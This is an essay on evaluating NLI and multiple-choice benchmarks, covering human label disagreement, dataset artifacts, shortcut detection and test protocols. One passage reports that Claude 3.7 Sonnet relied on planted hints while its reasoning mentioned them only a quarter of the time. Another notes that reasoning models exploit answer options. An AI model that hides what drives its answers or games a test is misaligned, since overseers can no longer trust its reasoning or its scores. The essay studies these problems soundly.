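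This requires many labels per example. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduces ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. One premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis says she is listening to music. SNLI's label is entailment, by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Most people would probably guess that she is listening to music, but few of the new annotators thought the premise established it. A model can therefore make the right default assumption and still give the wrong label.

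Nie and colleagues compare a model's probabilities q with the human shares p using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JSD(p, q) = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ), where m = (p + q)/2 and KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ)

In one example from the dataset, the premise is that "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Of 100 annotators, 69 chose contradiction and 31 chose neutral. A model that assigns 98% to contradiction and 2% to neutral has a distance of 0.30 from the annotators' distribution, using natural logarithms. A model that assigns 60% and 40% has a distance of 0.07. Both models would score the same on ordinary accuracy.

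| Compared with the 100 human labels | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every label | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.221 | 0.311 |
| 100 labels from other people | 0.061 | 0.070 |

RoBERTa-large had the highest accuracy of the models tested on both sets, but on MultiNLI it matched the human distribution no better than assigning equal probability to each label did. Later models do better. Madaan and colleagues found that the distance between the model and human distributions shrinks as models get larger, though it was still well above the distance between two groups of people. They also examined 40 MultiNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B got "wrong", and all left some room for interpretation.

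ChaosNLI overstates how often people disagree, because Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* points out this restriction. Some of the variation will also be error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a dataset that helps to separate mistakes from real differences in interpretation. Four annotators labelled 500 of the MultiNLI pairs and explained their choices. Two months later, they judged everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

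Replacing human annotators with language models would save money but lose most of the information. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) pooled the answers of 32 models on ChaosNLI. The pool matched the human distribution about as well as 2.3 randomly drawn human labels per pair on MultiNLI and 3.75 on SNLI. The models tend to make the same errors, so adding more similar models would raise these figures only to about 2.4 and 4.0, and five human labels per pair would still give a better estimate.

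Giving raters more context doesn't reliably make them agree, which matters for the proposal that models should ask for more context. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters single words, sentences or paragraphs, the variance of the ratings rose with length, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. They suggest that people with little context fall back on conventional defaults. This is some of the best evidence that readers share defaults, but they call it preliminary because longer texts are also harder to judge.

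*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) had the same five people judge 225 SNLI hypotheses, first against the caption and then against the photograph. Disagreement fell for 63 hypotheses and rose for 85, with no clear change on average. When the annotators split three to two on a caption, their mean confidence was 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous. So people often disagree because each is fairly sure of a different reading. The uncertainty of the 13 vision-language models only weakly tracked that of the annotators, so a threshold on model confidence would often miss the disputed pairs. A test of models that ask questions should therefore measure whether the reply to a model's question improves its answer.

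### Readers and good guessers

The main objection to testing on natural data is that a system that reads the premise and one that guesses well can get the same score. Suppose a default is right for 90% of a natural sample. A program that always follows it scores 90%, and so does one that reads every premise but makes mistakes on 10% of cases. Even if every cue in SNLI had a natural origin, a high score on it would also not show how well a system handles ordinary text, because workers wrote the hypotheses to fit assigned labels.

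The publisher wants the software precisely for the few summaries that misstate the article, so it isn't enough to reply that users care about correct answers, however a system finds them. That reply may be enough for sorting film reviews.

A better reply is to report accuracy separately on the exceptions, the examples whose correct label differs from what most people guess without the premise. The guesser scores zero on these, and the reader still gets about 90%. The Hard subset is similar, but it is based on a trained classifier's errors, while the exceptions are based on people's expectations. A contradiction containing "cat" could therefore be an exception even if a classifier labels it correctly without the premise. The two camps would still disagree about the remaining examples. Supporters of the natural-property view would keep them in the overall score because they consider following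 a sound default part of understanding language.

The view is currently hard to test because its supporters can call a correlation a fallback meaning or an artifact depending on whether they like it. The guessing experiment would let them commit in advance. If untrained people could barely beat chance on SNLI's hypotheses, few of the dataset's cues could count as shared defaults.

Researchers could train one model on data that keep the cues people do share and another on data that balance those cues across labels, then test both on natural text. If the regularities are natural, the first model should do better when the context gives little information, and no worse when the context overrides the default. If the balanced model did just as well in both cases, learning those correlations from the training data would not have helped.

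## Evaluation protocols that sort regularities before scoring

On the causal-role view, an evaluator has to know how a feature affects the correct label before deciding how a good model should respond when the feature changes. A model should ignore which name a sentence uses but take account of "not". Joshi and colleagues describe a different test for each case.

### One test for names, another for negation

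If a feature is irrelevant, the evaluator changes it and checks that the model gives the same answer. For the premise "Maria is rowing a boat" and the hypothesis "Maria is on the water", the evaluator could replace "Maria" with "Elena" in both sentences. Changing only one name could change the label, because the sentences might then describe different people. A model that always answers "neutral" would pass this test, so the evaluator should also report how often both answers are correct. Some language models answer the same question differently on different runs, so the evaluator can submit a few unedited examples twice to estimate how often answers change by chance.

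This test doesn't work for a necessary feature, because replacing "not" often should change the answer. Instead, the evaluator keeps the feature and varies the context so that the correct label changes. The aim is to find out whether the feature alone is sufficient to produce the model's answer. Here is a set of three for the hypothesis "The man is not sleeping":

| Premise | Correct label | Answer if "not" is enough for the model |
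|---|---|---|
| A man on a bench is fast asleep. | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| A man on a bench is reading a newspaper aloud. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| A man is lying on a bench. | Neutral | Contradiction |

A model that follows the shortcut gets a third of the answers right but never a whole set. The evaluator can score whole sets, as with a contrast set, but should report each feature separately. It also helps to repeat the test with the hypothesis "The man is awake", which has the same labels. If the model makes the same mistakes there, negation isn't the cause.

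Eisenstein regards many existing stress tests as checks on particular invariances, and choosing these invariances requires knowledge of the task. The evaluator should therefore publish the list of features and the behaviour expected for each before testing any model. Otherwise, the evaluator could easily call a feature irrelevant after seeing a favoured model ignore it.

### Two tests of word overlap that disagree

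Joshi and colleagues show how hard it is to vary only the context. They trained two models on MultiNLI and tested whether high word overlap was enough to make them answer "entailment". One test used the challenge set HANS, and the other used MultiNLI development examples in which the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words.

| Accuracy (%) | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MultiNLI, entailed | MultiNLI, not entailed |
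|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large's accuracy falls by 43.7 points on HANS when the hypothesis doesn't follow, but by only 3.5 points on MultiNLI. To keep the word overlap but change the label, HANS had to use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers", or the adverb in "Probably the artists saw the authors", which doesn't entail that the artists saw them. A model can therefore fail on HANS because it relies on overlap or because it never learned these constructions, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the size of the drop as a measure of how much the model relies on overlap.

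HANS is still good evidence of a bias towards entailment. A model that didn't understand passives and had no such bias would also get many of the entailed examples wrong, but both models got over 99% of them right. The MultiNLI figure may be misleadingly high. If a hypothesis takes nearly all its words from the premise but doesn't follow from it, the new word may well be "not" or "never". A model could then get the answer right by using a different cue, the negation.

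An evaluator could separate the two explanations by varying the overlap and the construction independently. For the premise about the senators and managers, the test would have four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Overlap | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The managers helped the senators. | High | Entailment |
| The senators helped the managers. | High | Neutral |
| The supervisors assisted the lawmakers. | Low | Entailment |
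| The lawmakers assisted the supervisors. | Low | Neutral |

A model that gets only the second hypothesis wrong is probably relying on overlap. A model that also confuses the last two has trouble with the passive or with the synonyms.

### Automating the tests

Writing such sets by hand takes time. Ravuru and Srivastava automated a similar procedure for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base models trained on MultiNLI. For each feature, they took examples that contained the feature but whose correct label was not the one associated with it. For instance, a model that relies on "never" should answer "contradiction" unusually often on these examples. They then had a language model remove the feature without changing the correct label, and measured how much the tested model's probability for the associated label fell.

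They tested ten features, including negation in the hypothesis, three kinds of word overlap and the length of the hypothesis. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten. On two sets of film reviews, they found no reliance on any of the 13 sentiment words they could test.

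Ravuru and Srivastava expected this difference. They consider sentiment words part of what the task measures, but they consider overlap and negation logically independent of whether a hypothesis follows. Joshi and colleagues treat overlap and negation as necessary because their meaning affects the label. These edits test only the wording, but an evaluator can test both wording and meaning.

In a check of 100 edits that the pipeline had accepted, 94 kept the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else fixed and that their edits often removed several features at once. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on what any one feature contributes. A fall in probability may not change the model's answer, so an evaluator should also report how many answers changed.

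### Multiple-choice tests without the question

Researchers have recently applied similar reasoning to multiple-choice tests, where a model that can pick the right option without seeing the question resembles a hypothesis-only baseline. They want to know how the model succeeds before calling its success a flaw. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found no evidence that memorisation alone explained such success, and found that models could sometimes infer the missing question.

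In October 2025, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU (college subjects) and Super GPQA (graduate subjects), giving them either the question with its answer options or the options alone. Written reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models had the question, but in only 15 when they had just the options. Longer reasoning made little further difference without the question.

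*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* covered 27 models and 15 benchmarks and concluded, less reassuringly, that reasoning models are especially good at exploiting the options. These models also had the question, so they could work backwards from the options or test each one against the question. The two results are compatible, because a model that scores low without the question may still exploit the options when it has the question.

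Balepur and colleagues sorted the models' written reasoning, known as traces, into five strategies:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Guessing the question | The question must be about how to get reliable results |
| Recalling a fact | It is true of all living things that they need energy |
| Ruling out false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Comparing the options | Three of the four resources are non-renewable |
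| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

A trace could contain more than one strategy, and shallow cues were less common than the other strategies combined. On ARC, the odds of a correct answer were about half as high when the trace contained a shallow cue, but MMLU showed no clear difference. When a model guessed the question on MMLU, its guess matched the original 77% of the time if its answer was right and 13% if it was wrong. The pattern on ARC was similar.

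### How far to trust a written trace

These results depend on whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. The models usually gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. GPT-5 identified the model's chosen option from its trace more than 90% of the time. Balepur and colleagues also altered 42 questions that the models had answered correctly, for example by repeating the correct option or replacing an option with "banana", and the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

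A model could also pass the first two checks by picking an option because of a shallow cue and then writing a plausible justification. The third check is stronger, but a banana among scientific explanations is obvious, and a model might not mention subtler cues, such as a slight difference in length or a word that often appears in correct answers. Balepur and colleagues call the traces "soft evidence", which seems fair.

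If a model's reasoning trace doesn't mention a shallow cue, that is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was A, and compared models' answers with and without the hints. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared to rely on a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. That model is from early 2025, and newer models may have a different rate, but many of them show users only a summary of their reasoning, which makes checking harder.

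Traces are more useful for choosing what to test. When a shallow cue appears in a trace, such as the car engine among kitchen items, the evaluator can remove that cue and see whether the model still succeeds. If negation appears in an NLI trace as a sign of contradiction, that would be a reason to run the test with "not" in three contexts.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that analysing an NLI model's internal computations could help find shortcuts, measure their use and repair them, without anyone having to guess the shortcut and write examples for it. The paper proposes a research direction, not a working protocol, and still considers test sets a necessary part of the evidence.

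### BenchMarker's two conditions

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea of inferring the question into a rule for checking whole benchmarks. The toolkit gives GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the answer options, and each model chooses an answer and guesses the question. Another language model judges whether the guessed question matches the original. A question counts as having a shortcut if the models choose the correct answer but their guess doesn't match the original question. The toolkit combines the three models' results by majority vote.

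The second condition can make a large difference. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of questions from the options alone, but only 6% met both conditions. The share meeting both was 12% on MMLU, 23% on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, and 31% on HellaSwag.

The judge agreed with people on 82% of 271 questions. Always answering "no shortcut" would have matched them on 64%. The sample deliberately included many questions that GPT-5 had already flagged, so the error rate on a whole benchmark may differ. Still, the 18% error rate on this sample is larger than the share of shortcuts found on MMLU, and small differences between benchmarks are probably not meaningful.

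The rule can also be wrong in principle. A model may rule out three false options without guessing the question, which Balepur and colleagues' earlier study counted as a legitimate strategy, but BenchMarker would call this a shortcut. It would do the same with a lucky guess. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would be right 15.6% of the time:

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64

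Models that know something about the subject will guess less often, so luck won't produce that many false alarms. Still, an estimate of how many it does produce would make the rates easier to interpret.

If shortcuts inflate scores, models should do better on questions that contain them, even when given the full input. Balepur and colleagues tested ten models and found no general advantage. On TruthfulQA, average accuracy was 60% on questions with shortcuts and 78% on the rest. Removing the questions with shortcuts left the ranking of the models unchanged. This suggests that the shortcuts the toolkit finds have little effect on comparisons between these models, though cues the toolkit misses could still have one.

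Applying the rule to NLI would mean asking a model to guess the premise from the hypothesis. Some of SNLI's best-known artifacts would then count as acceptable. A model that has learned how people make up false captions can guess from "Nobody wears a cap" that somebody in the premise wears a cap. A model that has learned the dataset's patterns could even guess from "Three cats race on a track" that the premise is about dogs. Both guesses could match the premise, but they would come from the workers' habits. So a correct guess at the premise doesn't show that a model has used the skill NLI is meant to test.

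### Changing the other options

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, avoid the problem of interpreting traces by changing the options. In a multiple-choice test, the answer to a question shouldn't depend on which wrong options appear beside it. They take several questions about the same passage, combine all their options into one list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. Each option can be used only once. For N questions and M options in total, the chance of guessing every answer is

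(M − N)! / M!

For five questions with four options each, the chance of guessing every answer from the combined list is 15!/20!, or about one in 1.9 million, compared with about one in a thousand when the questions are separate. A model that recognises the right answers should be just as accurate with the combined list, as long as no other option in it also answers the question. Eltahir and colleagues treat any drop in accuracy as credit that the original test gave for ruling out options.

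| Model, on reading questions from QuALITY | Separate questions (%) | Combined options (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1 | 58.3 | 14.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 56.2 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 23.7 |

The drop was larger for weaker models, and gpt-oss-120b fell behind Gemma 3 12B. To check whether the longer list alone caused the drop, Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated passages. All 11 text models then did at least as well as on the separate questions, so the drop depends on plausible alternatives in the list.

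The lost credit may have been deserved. A reader who rules out three options because the passage contradicts them has understood some of the passage. The method measures how much a model depends on a short list of options, but not whether it used the passage or a shallow cue to shorten the list. NLI has the same three labels for every pair, so the method can't be applied to it directly.

### Two systems with the same score

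An invented example shows how the three views' protocols can lead to different recommendations. Suppose that a hypothesis-only baseline gets 67% of a test set right, which makes those items easy and the other 33% hard. Two systems have almost the same accuracy overall:

| Accuracy (%) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 95 | 88 |
| Hard items | 70 | 84 |
| All items, with 67% easy | 86.8 | 86.7 |
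| All items, if 34% were easy | 78.5 | 85.4 |

If e is the share of easy items, A's lead over B in percentage points is

7e − 14(1 − e) = 21e − 14

The two systems tie when e is two thirds. B is better on data with fewer easy items, and A is better on data with more.

An evaluator who supports removal would report the baseline's 67% and separate scores for easy and hard items. Compared with the baseline, A gains 23.1 points on the hard items and loses 3.4 on the easy ones, while B gains 27.7 and loses 8.0. The evaluator would recommend B because its accuracy depends much less on the cues. Since the Hard subset has its own patterns, the evaluator would also check the result on a contrast set and on data collected another way.

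On the natural-property view, the choice between A and B depends on the text the system will handle. Suppose 80% of that text is easy in the same sense. Per 100 items, A would make 6 errors on hard items and 4 on easy ones, while B would make 3.2 and 9.6. A therefore leads by 2.8 points and is the better choice if all errors count equally. If an error on a hard item counts three times as much, B is better, with a weighted error total of 19.2 against 22. The evaluator would also ask people to guess the labels from the hypotheses. If people don't share the expectations that make the items easy, A's advantage on those items can't count as a good use of defaults.

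A supporter of the causal-role view wouldn't choose between A and B on these scores alone, because they don't show why the systems differ. They would report an invariance test for each irrelevant feature and a test in several contexts for each necessary one. If A answers "contradiction" for many entailed hypotheses with "not", but labels the same hypotheses correctly when they express the denial in other words, it is treating "not" as sufficient for contradiction. The evaluator would then recommend B for any use in which people might negate more or less often than in the test set, and would add counterexamples to A's training data.

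But A might pass these tests and fail on hard items mainly because they contain passives or unfamiliar words. Its lower score would then reflect a gap in what it has learned, and more examples with these features would be the better remedy. B's errors on easy items need the same examination. If B often overlooks "not" when the word changes the label, perhaps because its developers tried too hard to stop it relying on the word, A could be the safer choice for text with many negations.
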